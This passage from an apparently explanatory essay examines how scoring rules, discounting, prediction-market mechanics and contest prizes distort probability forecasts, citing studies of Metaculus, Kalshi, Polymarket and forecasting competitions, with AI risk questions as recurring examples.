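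Let $p$ be the probability that Alice wins the series and $q$ the probability that she wins it in the second match. A share $q/p$ of her wins come early, so the score after a win has an average weight of $1 + rq/p$. The score after a loss always has a weight of 1, because Alice can't lose the series before the third match. The event weight is therefore $1 + rq/p$, and the weighting formula turns it into Hoga and Lehmann's result for the best report, $G$:

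$$G = \frac{p + qr}{1 + qr}.$$

Suppose Alice has a 30% chance of winning the series and a 20% chance of winning it in the second match, and $r$ is 0.5. The best report is $(0.3 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1)$, or 36%. If the question were whether Bob would win, the honest report would be 70% and the best report 64%. Under either wording, the forecaster exaggerates the chance of the outcome that can be rewarded early. If $r$ or $q$ is zero, the honest report is best.

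The incentive to overstate the probability is weak in this example. Reporting 36% instead of 30% improves the forecaster's expected discounted Brier score by less than 2%, so few people would notice the advantage from their own results.

The wait is longer in the opening case, where the 20% chance of a crossing is spread evenly over 24 months. At an annual discount rate of 33%, the event weight is about 1.36 and the best report in January 2027 is 25%, compared with 50% under the faulty divisor. Ordinary impatience therefore distorts this forecast much less than a badly chosen divisor does, but a platform can't remove its effect by correcting the score's arithmetic.

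Any preference that gives the score more weight after one outcome than after another distorts reports, even without a constant discount rate. Hoga and Lehmann therefore compare the problem to the "forecaster's dilemma", where the public looks back at forecasts mainly after a disaster. The direction of the distortion depends on the question. Their example is whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive. That question could resolve early as Yes if the person is appointed, or as No if the person dies or somebody else is appointed, so the best report could be too high or too low.

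### Forecasts of when an event will happen

Some questions ask for a date instead of a yes or no, such as the Metaculus question about OpenAI's risk levels for AI self-improvement, which runs until 2041. The forecaster gives a curve, $F(t)$, which is the probability that the event will have happened by each date $t$.

A common score for such curves is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the forecast with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the date the event happens. It squares the gap between the two at every date and adds up the results, so lower is better. The squared gap at any single date is a Brier score. The platform can calculate the full score as soon as the event happens, because the step stays at 1 from then on.

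Hoga and Lehmann prove that a forecaster who discounts at a continuous rate $r$ does best to report a different curve:

$$G(t) = F(t)\,\frac{E[e^{-rT} \mid T \le t]}{E[e^{-rT}]}.$$

Here $T$ is the date of the event, or the deadline if the event hasn't happened by then, and $E$ denotes expected value. The top of the fraction is the average value of a reward across the dates up to $t$, and the bottom is the average across all dates. Because earlier rewards are worth more, the fraction is never below 1, and the reported curve is never below the honest one. In effect, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each date by what a reward on that date is worth to them, then rescales the results to total 100%.

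The shift can be large over long periods. Suppose someone is certain that a milestone will come within ten years and thinks it equally likely at any time in that period, so their honest median is five years. With an annual discount rate of 33%, their best report has a median of about 2.2 years and gives the first year a probability of 26% instead of 10%. As the discount rate grows without limit, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible date.

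If the event might never happen, the same shift raises the reported probability that it will happen before the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann's proof allows for this possibility, as any proof about questions with deadlines must. An earlier result by the statisticians Gneiting and Ranjan covers every strictly proper score, but only if no single date, including the deadline, has a positive probability.

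### What forecasters on Metaculus did

To test whether people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts on the 775 scheduled and 798 unscheduled events they had sorted by hand. They left out 35 questions that had resolved early but were due to run past August 2024, because keeping them would have made honest forecasts look too low. Lehmann (2025) treats this selection effect separately in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*.

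Scheduled events happened after 23.2% of the forecasts that gave them a 25% chance, and unscheduled events after 17.1%. But different people may have answered the two kinds of question, and the topics differed. Elections accounted for 25.3% of the forecasts on scheduled events and 2.8% of those on unscheduled ones.

To account for differences between forecasters, Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster with themselves. They included 202 people who had each forecast at least 40 scheduled and 40 unscheduled events, with at least 80 forecasts on each kind. Together these people made 215,581 forecasts. To balance the topics, Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely each question was to be unscheduled, then gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were unusual for their group. For example, a forecast about an unscheduled election event counted for more than one about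 an unscheduled pandemic event.

They then fitted a straight line for each person and each kind of event, relating the stated probability to the frequency of the event. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. On scheduled events the average slope was 1.067 and the average intercept was −0.051, which is close to perfect. On unscheduled events the slope was 0.129 lower, with a standard error of 0.012, and the intercept was about 0.01 higher, a difference that could be chance.

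The fitted lines give an average person's forecasts for events that happened at a given frequency. The last column below shows the event weight that would turn the forecast for scheduled events, treated as honest, into the forecast for unscheduled events.

| How often the events happened | Forecast if scheduled | Forecast if unscheduled | Event weight that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
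| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% | 1.28 |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% | 1.59 |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% | – |

The impossible 100.4% comes from extending a straight line too far. The unscheduled events never happened more than 90% of the time at any level of confidence, so even forecasts close to certainty were often wrong.

Hoga and Lehmann write that controlling for people and topics hardly changes their result, but this is true only of confident forecasts. Among events that received a forecast of 70%, unscheduled ones happened 9.4 percentage points less often than scheduled ones without the controls, and 8.1 points less often with them. For forecasts of 10%, the controls reduce the gap from 3.7 points to 0.3. The controlled comparison therefore finds almost no exaggeration at the low probabilities typical of AI risk, although an event weight should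 inflate small probabilities by the largest factor. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that a general tendency to overstate small probabilities hides the effect there.

The loss of accuracy is modest. Poor calibration added 0.0023 to the Brier score for scheduled events and about 0.011 for unscheduled ones, equivalent to constant errors of about 5 and 10 percentage points. If forecasts on unscheduled events had been as well calibrated as those on scheduled events, their Brier score would have improved by at least 3.5%. This is a minimum because Hoga and Lehmann divide the improvement by 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and the forecasters presumably did better than that. The calculation omits the controls, so some of the difference may come from the choice of topics and people.

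### Whether impatience is the cause

The study gives good evidence that people forecast too high on unscheduled events, but weaker evidence that they do so because they want their points sooner. Nobody assigned the questions at random, and Metaculus rewarded everyone in the same way, so something else about unscheduled events could explain the high forecasts. For example, people may overestimate how often things change. Hoga and Lehmann accept that their data can't separate a preference for early rewards from an error of judgement tied to unscheduled events.

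Hoga and Lehmann nevertheless favour impatience as the explanation because of evidence from questions that can resolve early only as No. If forecasters exaggerate whichever outcome can pay early, their forecasts on these questions should be too low. Metaculus had 197 such questions, including whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, with 28,667 forecasts. Compared with how often the events happened, these forecasts were lower on average than forecasts on scheduled events. But the pattern was less clear than for the main group, and most of the questions were about sports competitions, so Hoga and Lehmann couldn't repeat the full analysis. Adding these questions to the regression with the opposite sign leaves the slope change at −0.113, but that figure mostly reflects the much larger main group.

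Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that an error of judgement would reverse when the question is reversed. That is right for a habit of saying Yes too readily, but not for a habit of overestimating change. Someone who overestimates how often governments fall will give too high a probability that a prime minister leaves office and too low a probability that the same prime minister stays. An impatient forecaster would make the same two mistakes. The sports questions provide slightly better evidence, because a team's elimination isn't obviously the kind of change that people overestimate, but sports forecasts may have their own biases.

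The size of the gap is also hard to explain by ordinary impatience. The median forecast horizon was 118 days. Suppose every event happened on the day of the forecast and every No took the full 118 days to resolve. At an annual discount rate of 33%, the early points would be worth only 10% more than the late ones, an event weight of 1.10. The weight of 1.59 in the table would require an annual rate above 300%, or about 110% even over the mean horizon of 227 days.

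People might be especially impatient for rewards they can have immediately, which economists call present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated that people value a delayed reward at 0.938 of an immediate one if it is money and 0.750 if it is something else, on top of ordinary discounting. Points on a website are not money, so the second figure seems more relevant, and it would make immediate points worth a third more than later ones. But in this model the penalty is the same for every reward that isn't immediate. If a Yes would pay next month and a No next year, both are delayed and the penalty cancels out. Present bias in this narrow sense can therefore matter only for events that might happen within days. (Hoga and Lehmann use the term more loosely, for any preference for earlier rewards.)

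Hoga and Lehmann, by contrast, suspect that forecasters distort their reports far less than would maximize their discounted scores, because people like to be honest and may not understand the scoring. This could be true if people discount points much faster than money. Someone with an even chance of losing interest in the site within 118 days should value points at the end of that period half as much as points today, which could produce an event weight of up to 2. The comment by @yagudin describes this kind of loss of interest, but nobody has measured how common it is.

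Two further patterns in the data don't settle whether forecasters learned to chase early points. If they did, the most active ones might exaggerate the most, but Hoga and Lehmann found no strong relation between activity and the size of the effect. They also expected a larger effect in each person's first forecast on a question than in the last, because the first comes further ahead of the outcome. The slope changes were −0.124 for first forecasts and −0.115 for last ones, a difference well within the margin of error. With the intercepts included, events given a 50% chance fell short by about 5 percentage points in the first forecasts and 3 in the last. That difference is in the expected direction, but people who overestimate change would also make smaller errors when less time remains.

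A general bias in forecasts about the distant future is a less likely explanation. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that market prices for distant events were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Metaculus forecasts on likely unscheduled events had the opposite error: they were too high, so the bias Page and Clemen found can't account for them.

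The most direct test would be an experiment in which all participants answer the same unscheduled questions, but half receive their reward when the event happens and the other half always receive it at the deadline. If impatience is the cause, only the first group should exaggerate, whereas both groups should if the cause is that people overestimate change. Hoga and Lehmann also recommend a controlled experiment, partly because it would let researchers measure the discount rate.

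The study provides even less evidence about AI in particular. AI accounted for 2% of the forecasts on scheduled events and 3% of those on unscheduled ones, roughly 5,500 in all, and Hoga and Lehmann don't estimate the effect for them separately. Because the distortion should grow with the wait, it could be larger on AI questions that run for many years, most of which had not resolved by August 2024. The distortion could also help correct forecasts that would otherwise be too low. The people in the early 2025 survey who underestimated OpenAI's models would have been more accurate if something had pushed their forecasts up.

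### Four possible remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways to deal with the problem and find drawbacks in all of them.

An organiser could make rewards grow with time, so that a late reward is worth as much to the forecaster as an early one. At an annual discount rate of 33%, points awarded after two years would have to be 1.77 times as large as points awarded at once. This makes scores harder to understand, and the organiser has to know each forecaster's discount rate. With a 33% bonus per year in the opening case, a forecaster with exactly that discount rate would do best to report 20%, one who doesn't discount at all would do best to report 16%, and one with a rate of 66% would do best to report 24%. Matousek and colleagues found that estimates of discount rates vary widely and that people are less patient about health than about money, so a rate measured for money is a poor guide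 to how people value points.

Two prediction markets already pay a reward that grows with time. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, at rates similar to those of a savings account. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the idea in simulated markets where the traders were language models. Extending the wait from four days to two years made prices less accurate by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that loss. Interest worked mainly by increasing participation, raising the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% when the wait was short. The simulation doesn't show whether interest at savings-account rates would satisfy people who discount at 33%, or who mainly want points and recognition.

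Another option is to stop rewarding forecasts, but then forecasters would have less reason to read the test results, and nobody would find out whose warnings deserve attention. Rewards are also hard to remove because forecasters can still gain reputation. Most forecasts on Metaculus never earned any money, so if impatience explains the gap, reputation alone was enough to cause it. Metaculus tournaments pay cash prizes after a fixed time, which should reduce the distortion.

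Organisers could instead leave the rewards alone and correct the forecasts afterwards. On the fitted line for unscheduled events, a forecast of 36% would become 30%, and one of 79% would become 70%. This works whether the cause is impatience or an error of judgement, provided the pattern stays the same. But Hoga and Lehmann warn that their estimate is not a useful guide to the size of the effect in other settings, because it depends on how long people wait and how impatient they are. A correction based on forecasts that mostly looked less than a year ahead would be little more than a guess for a question that runs until 2041. It would also wrongly lower the forecasts of people who had been honest.

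As a remedy, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to reward everyone on a date fixed in advance. In the opening case, Metaculus would hold back the points until the end of 2028 even if Google reported a crossing in March 2027. The forecaster would then discount both outcomes by the same factor, the event weight would return to 1, and the best report would be 20%. But the forecaster would have less reason to do the reading, because at an annual rate of 33%, points awarded at the end of 2028 are worth only 57% as much in January 2027 as points awarded immediately. If the date is too far away, the forecaster may not care about the score at all.

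Organisers can shorten the wait by asking about several dates and paying for each answer on its own date. For example, they could ask whether Google will have reported a crossing by June 2027, by December 2027 and so on. The answers give only a rough version of the timing curve, and forecasters have to answer more questions. A fixed payment date also works only for rewards that the organiser controls. A researcher who predicts on social media that Google will cross the threshold gets the credit on the day Google announces it.

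## Profits in prediction markets

In a prediction market, early correct calls earn more even without a bonus for speed. A trader who buys a contract at 10 cents makes a bigger profit if the event happens than one who pays 30 cents after the news is out. This doesn't by itself reward exaggeration, because a trader who pushes the price above their own probability estimate is overpaying. The distortions come from trading with other people over a long period. Traders may hide what they know or buy only to resell, and they may leave an inflated price alone because correcting it would tie up their money.

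### How being early pays

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which the reward for being early is easy to calculate. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets anyone change the market's current probability at any time. Whoever does so receives the log score of the new probability and pays the log score of the old one, both multiplied by a constant $b$ that the market's sponsor chooses. A trader who moves the price from $r_0$ to $r_1$ therefore gets

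$$b\ln\frac{r_1}{r_0}\ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad b\ln\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

Suppose the market on Google's threshold stands at 10%, and a trader reads the test results and comes to believe 30%.

| New price | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't | Expected profit for a trader who believes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.693b | −0.118b | 0.125b |
| 30% | 1.099b | −0.251b | 0.154b |
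| 50% | 1.609b | −0.588b | 0.071b |
| 70% | 1.946b | −1.099b | −0.185b |

The trader does best by stopping at 30%. Suppose $b$ is $100 and the trader buys contracts that pay one dollar if Google reports a crossing. Moving the price to 30% means buying about 135 contracts for $25. Going on to 50% means buying another 85 at an average of 40 cents each, although the trader thinks they are worth only 30 cents.

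The starting price doesn't affect where the trader should stop, but it greatly affects the profit. If someone else has already moved the price to 25%, the trader expects only 0.006b from moving it to 30%, about one twenty-fourth of what they would have made by arriving first. The market therefore gives people a strong reason to read the test results early, and it keeps the event weight at 1.

The sponsor pays the traders' net profits. Each trader's payment for the old probability cancels what the previous trader received, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last prices. With $b$ at $100 and a starting price of 10%, the sponsor can lose at most $230. The blog post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats $b$ as the price the sponsor pays for information, and suggests lowering it once key information is public. Doing so would increase the reward for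 early work without favouring Yes, provided traders know the current $b$ when they trade.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents trading under Hanson's rule, states the two assumptions behind the best stopping point: the trader cares only about average profit, not risk, and ignores any profit from later rounds. A risk-averse trader will usually stop before the price reaches their belief, which leaves the price too close to where it started. The assumption about later rounds is more doubtful, because traders can trade again in those rounds.

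On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, customers trade with one another, so nobody is obliged to sell to a well-informed buyer. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) cites a theorem that perfectly rational traders with the same starting beliefs would not trade at all in such a market, because sellers would infer from any offer to buy that the buyer knows something. In real markets, people trade because they disagree or have other reasons to trade. Even then, a trader who alone holds some information can earn more by releasing it gradually than by moving the price at once.

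### When traders wait or bluff

Whether traders reveal information early depends on how it relates to what other traders know. Two pieces of information are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

Imagine that two traders have each tested the same AI model for a dangerous capability. Each test is right 80% of the time, the tests' errors are unrelated, and the market starts at 50%. These results are substitutes. Now imagine instead that the capability requires two separate skills, each with an independent 50% chance of being present, and that each trader has tested for a different one. The market starts at 25%, and the results are complements. If both traders report honestly, Hanson's rule gives them these expected profits:

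| What the traders know | First to trade | Second to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same capability | 0.193b | 0.126b |
| One test of each required skill | 0.216b | 0.347b |

In the first case both traders want to go first, and in the second both would rather wait.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the traders' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, as with the two tests of one capability, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. (In an equilibrium, no trader can gain by changing strategy alone.) If the signals are independent from the start, as with the two skills, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium, because traders can gain by waiting or by bluffing (trading against their own information to mislead others).

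A bluff costs nothing in expectation if nobody else trades before the bluffer reverses it. The trader who believes 30% when the price is 10% might first sell until the price reaches 5%, at an expected loss of 0.170b. If nobody else trades before they buy back up to 30%, they expect to make 0.324b on the second trade and 0.154b overall, the same as if they had traded honestly. If others believe the bluff and push the price down to 3% before the trader buys back, the expected total rises to 0.292b. But if others return the price to 10%, the trader expects to lose 0.016b overall.

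Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) show in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that traders compete to delay revealing their information when signals are independent from the start and everyone knows the order of trading. A trader whose last turn comes after a rival's last turn reveals nothing until the rival has finished. Gao and colleagues also report that a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami confirmed the earlier theory of Chen and colleagues when the order of trading was fixed and known to all, but real exchanges are less structured than that.

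Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extend the theory beyond these special cases. Under strict versions of the two definitions, traders always rush to reveal substitutes and delay revealing complements as long as possible. Chen and Waggoner also show that a sponsor can't, in general, turn complements into substitutes by choosing a different scoring rule.

Both patterns seem plausible for AI. Several evaluations of whether one model can help a novice make a weapon are probably substitutes, so traders should act on the results quickly. Evidence about Google's threshold for automating AI research seems closer to complements, because the model has to do all of a team's work. One trader may know that it can design experiments and another that it can run large training jobs, but neither fact is enough to show that the model meets the threshold. If traders delay, the market's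 warning would be late rather than exaggerated. If they bluff, the price could be wrong in either direction, since a trader with reassuring evidence could push it up before trading on that evidence.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a timeliness reward. The market multiplies gains and losses by a discount factor that shrinks after each round of trading, so traders profit less from a piece of information if they wait. In their two-trader model with independent signals, the expected gap between the price and the fully informed probability then shrinks exponentially. Like daily weights published in advance, the discount doesn't create an event weight.

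### Buying in order to resell

Most exchanges let traders sell before the question resolves, which makes long-term questions more attractive. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a market on whether the world will warm by at least two degrees between 2021 and 2121. Someone who buys Yes at 50 cents could sell at 80 cents after ten years of rapid warming. According to the column, selling early would help little if nearly all the information came just before the deadline instead of gradually.

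Resale also gives traders a reason to forecast the next price instead of the event. A trader might think a crossing has a 10% chance but expect excitement about next month's model launch to create an even chance that the price will be 20 cents afterward. Otherwise, the trader expects it to be 10 cents. The expected resale price is 15 cents, so the trader can expect to profit by paying 12 or 13 cents for a contract they believe is worth 10. If enough people do this, the price approaches 15 cents, which implies a 15% chance, before anyone has seen new evidence. This is premature overconfidence.

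The price rises this way only if other people's mistakes are predictable. Hanson notes that rational people who start from the same beliefs can't predict which way others will disagree with them. If everyone in the market were like that, nobody could expect the launch to raise the price on average. The price therefore becomes inflated only if some buyers overreact and too few sceptics have the money and patience to sell to them.

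A speculator who buys a contract on an unscheduled event to resell it also loses a little each month while waiting for excitement to raise the price. If the fair price in the opening case is 20 cents in January 2027, it falls to about 19.3 cents after a month without a report. That loss offsets the roughly 0.9% chance that Google reports a crossing during the month and the contract pays a dollar.

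### Why an inflated warning can last

Correcting an exaggerated price takes money, and the exchange may hold that money for years. Suppose the true risk of an event within two years is 5% but the price is 10 cents. A trader can buy No for 90 cents and get back 95 cents on average, a return of 5.6% over the two years. Cash at 4% a year would return 8.2% with no risk, so even a trader who knows the price is twice what it should be has no financial reason to correct it.

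With cash at 4%, the correction becomes worthwhile only when the price of Yes exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1-p}{1.04^2},$$

where $p$ is the true risk. Underpriced warnings have a similar problem, because buyers of Yes also give up interest. If all payments come at the end of the two years, they will pay at most $p/1.04^2$. Any price between the two limits can persist.

| True risk | Lowest price that can persist | Highest price that can persist |
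|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 cents | 8.5 cents |
| 5% | 4.6 cents | 12.2 cents |
| 20% | 18.5 cents | 26.0 cents |
| 50% | 46.2 cents | 53.8 cents |
| 90% | 83.2 cents | 90.8 cents |

For unlikely events, nearly all the room for error is on the high side. A true risk of 1% could trade at 8 cents for a long time, which matters for AI because many of its worst outcomes have low probabilities. (For an unscheduled event, the low limit is slightly higher than in the table, because Yes can pay early.)

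Interest on open positions removes most of this problem. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and positions, down from 4.05% when it announced the scheme. Only eligible residents of the United States or its territories with an average balance of at least $250 receive it. If outside cash earns 4%, Kalshi's interest lowers the highest price that can persist for a 5% risk over two years from 12.2 cents to about 6 cents. Interactive Brokers lists a similar payment of 3.13% a year on contracts from the exchange ForecastEx.

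Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but only for 13 sets of political and geopolitical questions. Several concern unscheduled events, such as whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027. None is about AI. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* explains that Polymarket chose these markets because they stay open for years and are prone to short-term speculation. That reasoning applies just as well to a question about an AI danger threshold in 2028.

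Interest on stakes doesn't compensate traders for research, however. *Mantic Monday* considers a market that invests everyone's stakes in an index fund growing 5% a year for a century. The fund alone multiplies the stake by 131, and correcting a 5% error in the market's price raises that only to 138. Someone who can find such errors could do far better by picking stocks, where growth of 6% a year would multiply the stake by 339. Over two years the effect is smaller, but a trader who reads the evidence and corrects a 10-cent price to 5 cents still earns only 5.6% on top of the interest.

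### How accurate early prices are

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest recent study of market prices by time remaining, finds that early prices are too close to 50%. Le analysed 353 million trades in about 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, with data up to the end of 2025, and estimated a slope relating prices to outcomes for each subject and time horizon. A slope of 1 means that prices match the frequencies of outcomes, assuming no general lean towards Yes or No. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and one below 1 means that they are too far from it.

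| Subject (Kalshi) | Last hour | 24 to 48 hours before the end | More than a month before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the calibration slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. At a slope of 1.32, if prices have no overall bias toward yes or no, events priced at 70 cents happen about 75% of the time and events priced at 10 cents about 5% of the time. Early prices are too close to 50 cents, so they understate probable dangers and overstate improbable ones, including those in most warnings of AI catastrophe.

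This agrees with Page and Clemen's earlier finding on distant events. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) also reports that Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias in data on about 300,000 Kalshi contracts. For likely events, this bias is the opposite of the error that Hoga and Lehmann found on Metaculus. Markets therefore show no sign of a general push towards bold early warnings, although they may still overprice unlikely events.

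Locked capital probably explains only part of the moderation in prices. If cash earns 4% a year, a contract on a 5% risk that resolves in three months could stay priced at about 6 cents, but not at 10. Kalshi also paid interest on positions for the last 14 months or so of the period. Le suggests that in politics, opposing traders with strong convictions may keep prices near the middle, but the data don't show the cause.

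The clearest exception is weather close to the deadline, where prices are too extreme. Le found a slope of 0.73 three to six hours before the deadline, which means that an event priced at 80 cents would happen only about 73% of the time. Le attributes this to traders overreacting when a forecast predicts, say, a storm. Traders in a market on AI risk could overreact to a startling test result in the same way, but weather contracts are at best a loose guide to how they would respond.

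These estimates are less precise than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades can concern the same event. Allowing for this makes Le's standard errors about 50 times larger, and roughly half the variation among the slopes turns out to be noise. The slopes can't show whether prices lean towards Yes, because a lean would appear in a separate term, the intercept, which Le's main comparison across horizons doesn't use. The study also doesn't separate scheduled from unscheduled events, so it can't test directly for the pattern Hoga and Lehmann found.

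Neither Le nor Moshrefi reports results for AI. People do trade on AI, and one of the ten Polymarket events that Pew Research Center (2026) chose to sample the site's users was "Which company has the best AI model end of April?" But that question had a fixed date only weeks away and concerned a ranking, not a danger. Le's comparison by subject leaves out a mixed category that includes technology launches and makes up 42.5% of the Polymarket markets in the data. Applying the average slope to an AI market that runs until 2028 would therefore be a guess.

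### The case for markets

In a prediction market, people who raise false alarms lose money. With $b$ at $100, a trader who pushes the price from 10% to 50% loses $59 if the event doesn't happen. An expert who makes the same claim in an interview may lose nothing. The market also pays other people to correct the price. Someone who still thinks the probability is 10% expects to make about $37 by moving the price back.

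Markets can also respond more quickly than expert surveys, which may take months to organise. A single trade can change the price, and Interactive Brokers says its prediction markets are open around the clock except during maintenance. Trading can be heavy when information arrives continuously. Moshrefi's study covers 23 million Kalshi trades on professional basketball, baseball and hockey games between early March and mid-May 2026. Prices were close to perfectly calibrated between 30 minutes and four hours before the end of a game.

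That result is encouraging but doesn't prove that prices keep up with the news, because an out-of-date price can also be well calibrated. Calibration also broke down in the final ten minutes, when teams priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suspects that traders facing a loss overpay for insurance. Extra time may also contribute, because a losing team that comes back often forces it, so the team's low price falls before the last ten minutes. If so, the traders' mistake was smaller than it appears.

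A market on AI risk would attract far fewer traders than one on a basketball game, but the profit from correcting a large exaggeration might still attract some. If the true two-year risk is 10% and the price of Yes has jumped to 50 cents, buying No returns 80% on average. If the risk is 5% and the price is 10 cents, buying No returns an average of only 5.6% over the two years, less than a savings account. Markets therefore correct large exaggerations better than small ones, such as a 10% estimate of a 5% risk.

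## Prizes and reputation for being first

A trader who pushes a price too far loses money in proportion to the mistake, but a contest that pays only its top few places gives nothing to everyone else, whether they narrowly missed a prize or came last. To win a prize, a forecaster has to beat the others, and an honest forecast can be a poor way to do that.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain why organisers use contests anyway. One large prize attracts publicity, as Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings did, and saves the cost of making many small payments.

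### Why winning differs from being accurate

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two people forecast the same event, and the one with the better Brier score wins the only prize. The first thinks the event is 80% likely and knows that the second will report 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If they report 95%, they win if it does happen, which they consider 80% likely. Exaggerating therefore worsens their expected score but quadruples their chance of winning the prize.

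Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. They proved that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Well-calibrated people can therefore look overconfident, although a reader who knows how competitive they are can correct for the exaggeration.

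A contest can push forecasts towards either Yes or No, whereas an event weight above 1 always pushes them towards Yes. Suppose ten forecasters all believe Google has a 20% chance of reporting a crossing, and the best score wins a single prize, with ties broken at random. If they all report 20%, each has a 10% chance of winning. Anyone who drops to 19% wins outright unless Google reports a crossing, so the others have reason to go lower still. But if everyone else reports 0%, a forecaster who reports 100% has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize. When eight people report 0% and two report 100%, each again has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody gains by switching.

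Those ten reports still average 20%, but no single report shows what its author believes. If Google reports a crossing, one of the two people who said 100% wins the prize and probably gains a reputation for foresight.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled both the games and what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. The time he spent modelling competitors didn't improve anyone's knowledge of basketball.

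### Whether more questions solve the problem

Luck matters most when a contest has few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numerical questions, 30 ordinary participants and one perfect forecaster, who knew the exact probability of every answer. With honest forecasts, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated contests, which is enough to show that distortion helped but not enough to show that distorting two forecasts was better than distorting one.

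With about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller. But in another of their simulations, with 100 participants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster still had only about a 10% chance of finishing in the top five. Some participants whose forecasts were off by random amounts had about a 15% chance. Their errors made their scores more variable, so a few scored very well by luck.

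*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that forecasters in a winner-takes-all contest may gain by misreporting their beliefs, however many questions the contest has. In the paper's example, an expert knows whether each event has a probability of 10% or 90%, while the other contestants know nothing and report about 50%. With 32 or more questions, the expert has a better chance of winning by reporting 30% and 70% than by staying close to 10% and 90%. The expert is so far ahead on average that the main danger is a run of bad luck, which does less damage to moderate forecasts.

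Contestants who are far behind have the opposite incentive, because they need luck to win. In a contest on AI dangers, the best-informed person might therefore understate a likely danger while poorly informed people made bold claims about it. Monroe and colleagues also show that two evenly matched rivals will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about each other's forecasts. When there are several strong contestants, Monroe and colleagues expect even the good ones to exaggerate, because each has to beat the best of the rest. They suggest showing less information on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know how far ahead or behind they are.

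### Prizes that depend less on rank

The squared prize formula at Metaculus has no sharp cut-off between ranks, although people with negative totals get nothing. If a forecaster has $T$ Peer points from other questions and scores $x$ on this one, their share is proportional to

$$(T+x)^2 = T^2 + 2Tx + x^2.$$

The middle term rewards honest forecasts, since they have the highest expected score. Exaggerated forecasts gain from the last term because their scores swing more, but that term matters little when $T$ is large.

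Suppose a forecaster believes 20%, everyone else reports 10%, and the forecaster's total from other questions is already known. If one person's score barely affects the total paid to others, the best reports are:

| Points from other questions | Best report for a belief of 20% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% (the highest Metaculus allows) |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 31% |
| 500 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The table suggests this is true for people who expect a comfortable total. The median Peer score on yes-or-no questions is only +2, so someone who always scored the median would need 250 questions to reach 500 points.

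The questions also need to be independent. Ten questions that all depend on the same model launch work like one question with scores ten times as large. The first row of the table then applies to a forecaster with no other points. Metaculus reduces the weight of questions it considers highly correlated. This matters in AI tournaments, where one strong model can settle several questions at once.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the single best strategy. They propose a lottery instead. With $n$ forecasters, each person's chance of the prize is

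$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,(\text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}),$$

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90% now has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 95%. An organiser who wants early forecasts can run the same lottery on daily scores, with the weights fixed in advance.

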